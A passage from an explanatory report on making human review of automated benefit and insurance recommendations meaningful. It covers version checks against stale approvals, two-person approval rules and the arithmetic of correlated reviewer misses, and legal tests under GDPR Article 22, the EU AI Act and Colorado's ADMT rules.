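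Some agencies might not want that. Hallam has read forty pages and Pereira has read one, so it could make sense to accept Hallam's decision and tell Pereira to stop. The version check alone is enough for this, as long as Pereira sees the message promptly. A claim number gives a simpler rule, that only the current holder can decide the case. It is more useful where reviewers also do things outside the record, such as phoning the applicant's doctor.

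### Why a queue needs both

Kleppmann distinguishes locks used for efficiency from locks used for correctness. If an efficiency lock fails, two machines do the same work and the bill goes up slightly. If a correctness lock fails, the result may be lost data or the wrong dose of a drug. A review queue uses the lease for efficiency and the version check for correctness.

| Situation | Lease alone | Version check alone |
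|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers ask for work at once | They get different cases | Both read the same case, and the database refuses the second decision |
| A clerk adds evidence during the review | The system saves a stale approval | The database refuses the approval |
| A reviewer saves after a colleague has taken over and decided the case | The old decision overwrites the new one | The database refuses the old decision |

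Leases and version checks are easy to confuse because both deal with people or programs interfering with each other. rotorsoft's framework has both, and according to its documentation, confusing them is the most common source of trouble for people reading its code. The framework lets a program save a change to a stream of events while another program holds a lease on that stream. An agency makes the same choice when it lets clerks add documents during a review.

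### What the version has to cover

Hallam changes only the decision in the record, so an engineer might put a version number on the decision alone. The clerk's report and the model's new recommendation would then leave the number unchanged, and Hallam's approval would pass the check at 9:28. Brandt would get a refusal that ignores the specialist's report. If Hallam's button sends only the word "approve", Brandt would instead get the award that the model now recommends and Hallam meant to refuse.

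Kung and Robinson's validation phase avoids this by checking everything a transaction has read, including data it does not change. Jurkovikj similarly wants the version to cover all information "whose change could make an action constructed against an earlier state unsafe". In Brandt's case, that means the evidence, the recommendation, the version of the model that produced it and the policy in force.

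The evidence and the recommendation belong to one case, so a change to either can raise that case's version number. It is safest for the database to do this automatically, because somebody will eventually write a program that doesn't. The model and the policy apply to thousands of cases, so the agency can give each its own version number, send those numbers to Hallam's screen with the file, and compare all of them when she saves. The comparison has to happen in the same step as the write, or a new policy could take effect between the two.

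Suppose the agency replaces a faulty model at noon, while recommendations from the old model are still in the queue. The files have not changed, so reviewers will go on approving those recommendations unless the version also covers the model. If it does, the agency can refuse the approvals until the new model has processed the cases again. Policies need more care, because a new rule may apply only to applications received after a certain date. Hallam's decision should depend on the policy that governs Brandt's application, which may not be the latest one.

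A version check that covers too many fields also causes problems. If correcting Brandt's phone number raises the version, Hallam will have to confirm her decision again unnecessarily. After enough of these interruptions, she may start to confirm without looking. The agency could leave out fields that cannot affect entitlement, but it should do so cautiously. Reviewers will complain about unnecessary warnings, but if a relevant field is left out by mistake, nobody will be warned when it changes.

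### Changes between the approval and the letter

Even a complete version check at the moment of saving can't catch later changes to the file. Suppose Hallam approves the refusal at 9:31, the specialist's report arrives at 14:00 and the agency prints its letters at 18:00. By then, her approval is out of date. The agency should therefore record that she approved a refusal based on version 7 of the file, and check the version again before printing. Her own save raises the version to 8, so the printing program should hold the letter if the version is higher than 8.

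The same gap exists on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. A programmer proposes changes in a pull request and a colleague approves it, but hours or days may pass before anyone merges the changes into the main code. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an option under which GitHub records the exact differences between the old and new code at the time of approval. If these differences change, GitHub dismisses the approval as stale, and nobody can merge the pull request until someone approves it again.

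The option is off unless a project turns it on. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, a recommendation from an open-source security group, explains that with the option off, a programmer can get approval for one piece of code and then push another, and an attacker can add dangerous code just before the merge.

*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes three gaps that GitHub closed that year. Programmers had been able to prepare a merge on their own computers, add unreviewed changes and send the result to the protected code. GitHub had also added up approvals from separate pull requests if these contained the same code for the same destination, so code could go in without any one request having the approvals it needed. To close the third gap, GitHub now dismisses approvals when there is a change in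 the merge base, the point where the proposed changes split off from the main code, even if the programmer hasn't touched the proposal. An agency has a similar problem when Brandt's file stays the same but the policy changes.

This strictness annoys people. *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline*, Bazarova's help page for the deployment tool Gearset, describes what happens when teams approve several pull requests and merge the first. GitHub dismisses the approvals on all the others, even though their contents have not changed. For complex pull requests, GitHub offers a compromise that keeps old approvals as long as someone other than the last person to change the code has approved the result. But it recommends dismissing stale approvals if a team is worried about people adding unapproved content.

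By default, administrators can bypass all of these rules. A benefits agency should check whether its own software has the same exemption, because a manager who can force through a decision based on an old version of the record can overwrite Pereira's award as easily as Hallam could.

### Copies, background programs and repeated clicks

A version check needs a single current record to compare with. Large systems often keep copies in several places to stay fast and survive failures. Suppose Hallam's office uses a copy in Dublin, Pereira's uses one in Frankfurt, and both reviewers have read version 9. Each saves a different decision within the same second. Both saves pass the check because each copy is still at version 9, and the two copies then have to be reconciled.

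AWS warns that version checks do not work as expected in DynamoDB's global tables, which copy data across regions and keep the latest write when writes conflict. A write in one region can replace a write in another without any comparison. AWS leaves customers to handle such conflicts in their own programs. The simplest solution for an agency is to send every claim and decision on a given case to the same region. Leases need this too, because otherwise two reviewers could claim the same case.

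Programs that bypass the check cause a similar problem within a single database. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) requires background jobs, administrators' tools and data migrations to follow the same rules as everyone else. If a nightly program rewrites the dates in Brandt's file without raising the version, Hallam's old copy will still look current the next morning.

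Repeated submissions can trigger false alarms. Suppose Hallam approves an application at 9:31, the database saves her decision as version 8, and the network loses the reply. Her browser resends the approval with version 7. The check prevents a second decision, but Hallam sees a message that somebody else has changed the file, even though the change was her own. The HTTP standard allows a server to report success if the requested change has already taken effect, but warns that this is risky when several people send very similar requests. If Hallam and Pereira both refused the same application, the server might report that Hallam's refusal had been saved when the record contained Pereira's.

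An idempotency key avoids the confusion. The browser creates a random number when Hallam presses the button and sends the same number with every retry. The server stores the number with the result and, if the number arrives again, returns that result and does nothing else. The key also helps with actions outside the case record. If the agency's payment program receives the same award twice, it can match the number and pay only once. A key cannot replace a version check, though, because Hallam's first attempt would have a new key even if her copy of the file was hours old.

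### "Save anyway"

After refusing a save, the system has to give Hallam a way to continue. Zakharchenko lists three options: an error message with a prompt to reload, a screen showing both versions, or an automatic merge of changes that do not conflict. Merging works for the checklist, where Zoe and Marcus ticked different boxes, but it would be a mistake in Brandt's case. The clerk added a report and Hallam filled in a decision. Because these changes do not overlap, a merge would keep both, leaving a stale approval based on the record as it was before the report was added.

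Some software has a "save anyway" button that resends the old decision with the new version number, so it passes the check even though the reviewer hasn't seen what changed. Jurkovikj prohibits such blind retries and requires the sender to look at the current record and reconsider the change first. Programs often retry automatically, and rotorsoft's documentation describes reloading and retrying as the standard pattern. This is fine for a program that recalculates its answer from the new data, but a computer cannot recalculate Hallam's approval, which is her judgment about the file she read.

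A better conflict screen would keep Hallam's notes, show her the specialist's report and the change in recommendation from refusal to award, and leave the decision blank. If Pereira has already decided the case, the screen should only show that and offer her the next case. Reopening a decided application should be a separate procedure, with its own logged reason.

Even when the screen shows everything a reviewer needs, the reviewer can click through without reading it. A correct version number proves only which record the system displayed. The log can show whether the specialist's report had arrived in time, if that is later disputed, but not whether Hallam took it into account.

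## Second approvals: how they work and what they should add

If Hallam overlooks a specialist's report that has been on page 31 from the start, a version check will not stop the refusal. An agency can guard against this by requiring a second person to approve the refusal before it takes effect.

### Two keys

Two-person rules are older than computers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included them among eight design principles as "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because the owner can give the keys to different people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. They credit R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the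 idea applied to computers.

The principle protects better against dishonesty than against mistakes. A corrupt reviewer who wants to pay a friend has to find an accomplice, and most colleagues will refuse. But Hallam and Pereira can both approve a payment in good faith after skipping the same page, so the second approval stops Hallam's mistake only if Pereira notices it.

Banks have a similar rule called maker-checker, in which one employee (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) approves it. BaFin's *MaRisk* (2026), the German financial regulator's rules on risk management, applies the idea to lending. Riskier loans need votes from both the front office, which brings in the business and proposes the loan, and the back office. The two offices must have separate chains of command up to and including the board, so that no sales director can order the checker to agree. The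 separation also applies when someone stands in for an absent colleague.

A second approval has to involve two people in addition to the model. In a bank, the maker is a person whose approval counts. If a benefits agency treated the model as the maker and Hallam as the checker, only one person would review each decision.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose the agency requires two approvals for every refusal. Brandt's case then passes through some of these states:

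| State | What has happened | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has recommended a refusal | A first reviewer decides |
| First approval | Hallam has approved the refusal | A different reviewer decides |
| Second approval | Pereira has approved the same version | The system checks both approvals and carries out the decision |
| Executed | The agency has refused the application and sent the letter | Brandt can appeal |
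| Expired | The deadline has passed without a second approval | A senior reviewer takes the case |

The software has to make certain that the approvals come from different people, that nobody approves their own proposal and that both approvals apply to the current version of the file. It can store each approval in a separate table with the case number, the version and the reviewer's name, and then check everything in the command that carries out the decision:

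```
UPDATE cases
SET status = 'executed'
WHERE id = 4172
  AND version = 7
  AND status = 'proposed'
  AND (SELECT count(DISTINCT person)
       FROM approvals
       WHERE case_id = 4172
         AND version = 7
         AND person <> cases.proposed_by) >= 2;
```

`DISTINCT` means that two clicks by Hallam count as one approval. The last condition doesn't count approval from whoever proposed the decision. That is normally the model, but if Hallam rewrites the recommendation, she becomes the proposer and two other people have to approve it. A bank would count her proposal as the first of the two votes. A rejection changes the status, so the command no longer applies.

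If a clerk adds a document, the file moves to version 8 and both approvals stop counting, without anyone having to delete them. Recording an approval must not raise the version number, or Hallam's approval would become invalid as soon as it was recorded.

Approvals can also lapse because of a change in the reviewer's authority. Suppose the agency suspends Hallam for fraud an hour after she approves a payment. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that a system which remembers the result of an authority check has to update that result when the authority changes. When the software carries out the decision, it should therefore check that both reviewers are still entitled to approve the case.

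The database compares accounts, and one person may be able to use two. If Hallam covers for her team leader and uses the leader's login, she can approve the same case twice. An administrator who can create accounts, or lower the number of required approvals from two to one, can also push a decision through alone. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, to find out whether a user called O'Hara can get at a file, one has to check whether he can change the access rules, and then whether he can change who may change them.

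The system also needs a rule for missed deadlines. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that systems deny access by default. This is sensible for a payment, because the money stays where it is if nobody gives the second approval. But Brandt has no income while he waits, so leaving his case undecided harms him almost as much as a refusal. When a deadline passes, the system should send the case to someone who will decide it promptly, and it should never treat the missed deadline as consent.

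Sometimes waiting for a second person would do serious harm. An applicant may lose her home on Saturday unless the agency pays her on Friday evening, when only one reviewer is at work. The software can let that reviewer approve the payment alone if she gives a reason, and then queue the case for a colleague to review on Monday. Refusals rarely need such an exception. BaFin's rules make a similar exception for bank directors with the authority to decide loans alone, who can override the two votes, but the bank must highlight the decision in its risk report.

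Emergency exceptions rely on the log to discourage abuse. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this approach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet: a thief can break into the cabinet, but not without leaving damage. They add that computer systems rarely rely on this approach, because a clever attacker can erase the traces. Reviewers who can use the emergency exception should therefore be unable to edit the log.

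### Which decisions need two people

Few organisations can realistically require two approvals for everything. BaFin lets banks decide which loans are low-risk enough for a single vote, and expects these will normally include standardised mass-market lending. A threshold in euros is easy to program, but people can get around it by splitting a payment of €12,000 into two of €6,000. The software should add up related payments before it applies the limit.

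Money is also a poor guide to what a decision means to the person affected. Refusing Brandt €900 a month is a small matter for the agency, but it may be his whole income. Three considerations seem more useful:

- **Irreversibility.** The agency can pay Brandt his arrears after an appeal, but it can't give him back a flat he has lost in the meantime.
- **Size of the harm.** A wrong decision about a drug dose may kill someone, while a wrongly deleted post usually does little damage.
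- **Loss of liberty or income.** A person in detention or without money is badly placed to fight the decision.

By these criteria, refusing or ending benefits is usually more sensitive than awarding them. The US Social Security Administration's compulsory checks, however, cover favourable decisions and so protect public money.

The EU's AI Act requires two people to check matches from one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the significant consequences of an incorrect match as the reason. The two people may come from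 different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because a false match by the police or at a border can get someone detained, which is a more serious harm than being turned away from a stadium.

The rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private stadium that installs face recognition in 2026 and does not significantly change the design may therefore never need a second person. The rule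 also would not help Brandt, because it covers only biometric identification.

### How much a second approval should add

Suppose two reviewers, Hallam and Pereira, each miss 20 per cent of wrong recommendations. If their misses are unrelated, Pereira misses a fifth of the errors that Hallam missed, so only 4 per cent get past both. But reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the share that gets past both is likely to be higher.

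Let m be the miss rate of each reviewer and r the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. The share of wrong recommendations that both miss is:

P(both miss) = m² + r m(1 − m)

To see why, we score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the share of errors that both miss. If both reviewers have miss rate m, that average equals m², the product of their average scores, plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is r times the variance of one reviewer's score, which is m(1 − m).

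| Miss rate of each reviewer | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| 60% | 36% | 42% | 48% | 60% |

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many errors get past both as when their misses are unrelated. The second reviewer catches a share of (1 − m)(1 − r) of the errors that the first missed, where m is the miss rate and r is the correlation. Pereira catches 80 per cent of errors when he works alone, but only 40 per cent of those that Hallam has missed.

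This can happen even when reviewers don't influence each other. Suppose the model makes 150 wrong recommendations, of which 100 are obvious enough that nobody misses them and 50 are hard. Hallam and Pereira each miss 60 per cent of the hard ones, or 30 cases, so each has an overall miss rate of 20 per cent. Even if they never communicate, they will both miss about 18 of the 50. That is 12 per cent of the 150, the same as with a correlation of 0.5. Keeping reviewers apart therefore can't remove the correlation that arises because some cases are harder than others.

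A weak second reviewer adds little even when the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. In the first example of Hallam and Pereira, Hallam missed 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and Pereira missed 95 per cent. With Pereira as the second approver, 57 of Hallam's 60 would still get through. Pereira would also reject about 45 of the 890 correct recommendations that Hallam had approved.

When two reviewers must both approve a recommendation, their wrong rejections add up. If each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good recommendations and their errors are independent, both approve only 90.25 per cent of them (0.95 × 0.95). The second approval therefore raises the share of good recommendations blocked from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent.

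### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists have studied the same trade-off in organisations that choose between projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a hierarchy, where two levels must approve a project in turn, with a "polyarchy", where either of two independent decision-makers can approve it. If each approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p) (*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, 1985). The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

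The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, with a miss rate of 20 per cent, a wrong rejection rate of 5 per cent and no correlation. It also includes a rule under which two people review every case and a third decides if they disagree.

| Rule | Wrong recommendations approved | Right recommendations blocked | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval | 20 | 45 | 1,000 |
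| Both must approve | 4 | 88 | 1,875 |
| Either can approve | 36 | 2 | 1,125 |
| A third person decides splits | 10 | 7 | 2,118 |

Requiring both approvals prevents 16 wrong decisions and blocks 43 more right ones. Leaving staff time aside, it is worth doing if a wrong decision does at least 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a right one. Sah and Stiglitz reach the same test by looking only at the cases on which the two reviewers disagree and asking whether the organisation would gain or lose by letting them all through. There are about 118 of these cases, 32 of them wrong.

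For Brandt, the answer depends on what a block does. If blocking a refusal only means that someone reviews it again, this takes the agency perhaps half an hour, and a wrong refusal is easily 2.7 times worse. If the agency instead required two approvals for an award, each block could leave a disabled person without money.

### When the reviewers disagree

BaFin requires banks to reject a loan or pass it to a higher level if the two votes differ. If a committee decides, its voting rules must prevent other members from outvoting the back office. A bank can safely reject a disputed loan because the worst result is usually lost business, but a benefits agency that blocks a disputed refusal must still give Brandt an answer.

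The table's figures, which favour a third reviewer, assume that reviewers make unrelated errors. In the example with 50 hard cases, each reviewer misses 60 per cent of them, so a majority of three is usually wrong about them. On average, the majority approves about 32 of the 150 wrong recommendations, compared with 30 for a single reviewer. The third reviewer should therefore have something the others lacked, such as medical training, more time or permission to phone the hospital.

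If a second reviewer rejects a case, the agency should also not keep sending it to others until one approves it. If Hallam has approved a wrong refusal and the system tries up to three second reviewers, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will approve it, even if the reviewers' errors are uncorrelated. The share of errors that get through rises from 4 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

### Whether the second person sees the first decision

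BaFin's rules require the back office to base its second vote on at least a plausibility check, which considers whether the decision is understandable and defensible. The checker needs access to all the important documents but doesn't have to repeat the front office's work. A plausibility check saves time and can expose weak reasoning, but it is less suited to finding what the first person left out. If Hallam's notes give sensible reasons for refusing Brandt and don't mention page 31, those reasons will look sensible to Pereira too.

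Alternatively, Pereira could decide without seeing Hallam's decision. The AI Act's word "separately" suggests this approach, although Article 14 does not say that the second person must be unaware of the first person's decision.

If only approved cases reach the second queue, Pereira can tell that Hallam approved them even when Hallam's name and notes are hidden. Sah and Stiglitz make the general point that an organisation's structure itself gives its members information. To hide Hallam's decisions, the agency would also have to send Pereira the cases Hallam rejected. In the example, that would raise the number of reviews per 1,000 cases from 1,875 to 2,000. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) describes this difference in workload between a committee whose members all examine everything and a hierarchy that passes on only what the lower level has approved.

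An agency could combine the two approaches by having Pereira record a provisional decision before the software shows him Hallam's notes. He would still do a full review, but could then use anything she had found.

### Staff time, delay and less careful reviews

All these calculations keep the miss rate fixed, but a second approval may change how carefully people work. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, rational decision-makers at both levels of a hierarchy apply laxer standards than the members of a polyarchy. The lower level knows that someone will recheck what it accepts, and the upper level knows that someone has already checked. In the example, only 20 of the second reviewer's 875 cases are wrong, so the reviewer might reasonably expect any given file to be fine.

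Reviewers may also have less time. At 21 minutes a case, 1,000 single reviews take 350 hours. If the agency introduces second approvals without hiring anyone, the same 350 hours have to cover 1,875 reviews, which leaves about 11 minutes for each. If the hurry and the laxer standards raise each reviewer's miss rate from 20 per cent to 45, two approvals would let through as many errors as one careful review did. With a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers' misses, a rise to 31 per cent would have the same effect.

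If there are enough staff to keep reviews at the full 21 minutes, the second reviews take an extra 306 hours. That is about 19 hours for each wrong decision prevented if the misses are unrelated, and 38 hours if their correlation is 0.5. Applicants also have to wait in a second queue, which matters most when a case is urgent.

A threshold for second approvals limits all of these drawbacks. If only a tenth of cases need a second approval, and the first reviewers approve them at the usual rate, the agency has about 88 more reviews to do. Without new staff, the time available for each review falls from 21 minutes to about 19.

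## The case for human review as a safeguard, and what the law asks of it

Second approvals take a lot of staff time, and even a single review is slow. But people hope review will do more than prevent errors.

### What a person can add

A model works from the record, and Brandt's record is incomplete. Suppose his doctor's form has a tick next to "fit for light duties". Hallam has seen two hundred forms from that clinic and knows that its receptionist ticks the box by default. Unlike a model that has only the form, she can ring the clinic and ask.

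She may also recognise a case that the rules did not foresee. Suppose the agency treats anyone who has done office work in the past five years as able to return to it. Brandt spent three weeks at a desk because his back hurt too much to lift boxes. The model counts this as office experience, but Hallam can see that it is evidence of his injury. The model may not flag such a case for review. The EDPS warns that even a system that detects its own uncertainty may not hand over a case unless it has an explicit mechanism to do so. This is a reason to have a person read every file, even when the model's output shows no sign of uncertainty.

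People can also answer for what they decide. If Brandt appeals, a tribunal can ask Hallam why she gave the specialist's report so little weight, and her employer can retrain or discipline her if she has no good answer. Brandt can argue with someone who has the power to change the result. But holding Hallam responsible is fair only if she had a real chance to decide differently. The EDPS wants organisations to look for the causes of a failure in the alerts, procedures and tools they gave their staff, rather than scapegoat the reviewer.

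### The jobs a reviewer may have

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price sort these purposes into roles. They argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is there to do. The table applies seven of their roles to Brandt's case.

| Role | What Hallam does | Does it still work if she catches few errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Finds the report on page 31 and rejects the refusal | No |
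| Resilience | Stops approving when a faulty update makes the model refuse everyone | Perhaps, because such a failure is easier to see |
| Justification | Gives reasons for the decision | Yes, if the reasons are her own |
| Dignity | Considers Brandt's situation as one person looking at another's | Yes, if she reads the file |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Yes, though this may be unfair to her |
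| Friction | Slows the agency down, so that it can't refuse thousands of people in an afternoon | Yes |
| Interface | Explains the system to Brandt and takes his corrections | Yes |

The other two, less flattering roles are the stand-in, who is there to show that somebody has acted on a concern about automation, and the "warm body", whose presence preserves a job.

A review with a high miss rate can therefore still be useful, but most of the roles in the table require a reviewer who has at least thought about the case. If Hallam rubber-stamps the refusal, the reasons she signs are the model's, and Brandt's case has received no consideration beyond the software's assessment. Only friction is largely unaffected by rubber-stamping, and an agency could add that more cheaply by making the software wait.

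The other roles also have to be weighed against the errors a reviewer adds. In the earlier example, Pereira's review left the agency with 40 more wrong decisions than the model alone would have made. He would still give Brandt a person to complain to, but that hardly justifies the extra errors. The EDPS quotes a warning from Crootof and colleagues that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", with human slowness holding up the machine and human bias undermining its consistency.

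### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Under European data protection law, a human reviewer's involvement in a decision determines which rules apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It forbids them unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

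Refusing Brandt a benefit has a legal effect. The agency would need one of the three exceptions if the model refused him by itself, but Article 22 does not apply if Hallam makes the decision. The agency therefore has an incentive to put somebody like her at the end of the process, whether or not she does anything there.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored how likely a woman was to repay a debt, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no one to explain the refusal, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the bureau would have had no decision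 to explain.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude more broadly that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had full power to decide otherwise. They reason that the Court looked at the whole process of granting the loan, not just at who had formal responsibility. On this reading, Hallam's authority to reject a recommendation would not be enough to take the agency outside Article 22.

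It is uncertain how far this reaches. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas Hallam and the model work for the same agency. "Strongly" is also hard to measure, because a high rate of agreement, like that of the Spanish police with VioGén, can have innocent causes. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is unclear how much human involvement is required, and almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

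### The UK's test

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

A signature is therefore not enough, but the Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend or what she must read. Ministers can make regulations declaring that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. Until they do, an agency has to rely on guidance and common sense.

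The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify in general, but kept tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as medical records. A shop that uses software to refuse someone credit now has less need for a human reviewer. Brandt's application depends on medical reports, so it still matters a great deal whether Hallam's involvement is meaningful.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

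Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

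The Act classes software that assesses entitlement to public benefits as high-risk, but Article 14 does not bind Brandt's agency yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed all of the article, including the two-person rule, for listed systems until December 2027, or August 2030 for public authorities' older systems.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. Their main objection is that it gives the duty to address this bias to the provider, when the duty should fall on the deployer instead or as well. Research links automation bias to tiredness, workload, training, accountability, the difficulty of the task and how the screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other factors, and its duties under Article 26 do not mention automation bias.

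In Brandt's case, the model's provider could satisfy a lenient regulator with a notice warning that users may rely too heavily on recommendations. Hallam would read it on her first day and still have forty files to review before lunch. The provider cannot reduce her quota, and the agency could claim that the Act does not require it to. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read with Article 14, so that "necessary support" includes protection against automation bias. They also argue that a notice alone should not satisfy the provider's duty, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Both readings are plausible, but no court has yet confirmed either.

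A provider that takes the duty seriously might have its software warn about its own recommendations so often that reviewers reject too many good ones. The provider can cite those warnings as evidence of compliance, while the agency and its applicants suffer from the extra mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of error because it at least leaves the decision with a person.

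The duty is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong approval seldom proves automation bias, because Hallam may have weighed the evidence and made an ordinary mistake. Proving bias usually requires an experiment or evidence from many decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely on experts who examine working conditions and the timestamps of decisions.

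Even then, people may disagree about which outcome was right. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, a provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of another's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and the selection fails the provider's test. An employer might still judge the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might agree with either side. A regulator would struggle to show that the reviewer was biased towards the machine's answer without first settling whether that answer was wrong.

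They propose that the technical standards now being drafted refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that deployers should have to follow that research too. They think testing each oversight arrangement by experiment could be the "gold standard", but they expect little willingness to bear the cost.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado puts the burden of proof on the organisation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the bill is narrower than the 2024 law it replaces, which never took effect.

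Suppose Brandt applies to a private disability insurer in Colorado where Hallam works. Under the Act, the model's output materially influences her decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by recommending an outcome. If it does and the insurer refuses Brandt, the insurer has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. Brandt can ask for a "meaningful human review", which the insurer must offer as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence, such as the specialist's report, and must not "default to the system output".

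The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. An output that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". A reviewer who has to approve a recommendation sees it before deciding, so the presumption applies to every recommendation that needs approval.

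To rebut the presumption, the organisation must show that the person who decided did an "independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology). The evidence can also cover whether that person had enough time, expertise and authority to conduct their own review, and whether the decision departed from the output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it by documenting the review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on the list cannot.

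The August draft of the rules, in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), made agreement between the decision and the output one of four factors in judging whether the output had been trivial. Business groups objected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that a person may reach the same conclusion independently, from separate evidence. The objection is fair, because if a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 90 per cent of cases. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of influence. The other draft factors are more useful, especially whether the person saw the primary evidence or only the output.

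Disagreement is weak evidence too, since most of Pereira's rejections in the earlier example were mistakes. If an organisation encouraged reviewers to reject a few cases each week, they would look independent on record, but the organisation's decisions would be worse.

### What a review record needs

An audit log that shows only when Hallam opened the file and when she approved the refusal is weak evidence under Colorado's rules. The log would be more useful if it also recorded which documents she opened, any phone calls she made and a short explanation in her own words that refers to the medical reports. The insurer should also keep proof of her training and her authority to override, and show that her workload allowed 21 minutes for a file like Brandt's. A checkbox labelled "I have considered the evidence" would add almost nothing, and neither would reasons that the model drafted for her.

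The Colorado General Assembly requires organisations to keep, for at least three years, the records they need to prove compliance, including the software's version identifiers. This makes the version numbers of the file, the recommendation and the model legal evidence.

If the insurer uses its records to prove that the model did not materially influence Hallam's decision, the Act's duties towards Brandt no longer apply to that decision, including the duties to explain it and to provide another human review. That makes sense if she judged the case herself, but if the records only make it look that way, Brandt loses his remedy because of paperwork he has never seen.

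The Act also exempts tools that solely summarise or organise information for a person to review. If the insurer switched off the recommendation but kept the summary, which still omits the specialist's report on page 31, Hallam could be misled just as badly, but the software might no longer fall under the Act.

When Brandt does get a second review, according to Staney, the insurer has to confirm his request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI may not assist, which at least prevents the model that made the recommendation from being used to review it.

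For now, the law poses little risk to a careless insurer. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the adopted rules cover both activities. As of early December, however, the rules were not yet final, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) quotes a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and complains that it is not binding.

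### Twelve assumptions about oversight

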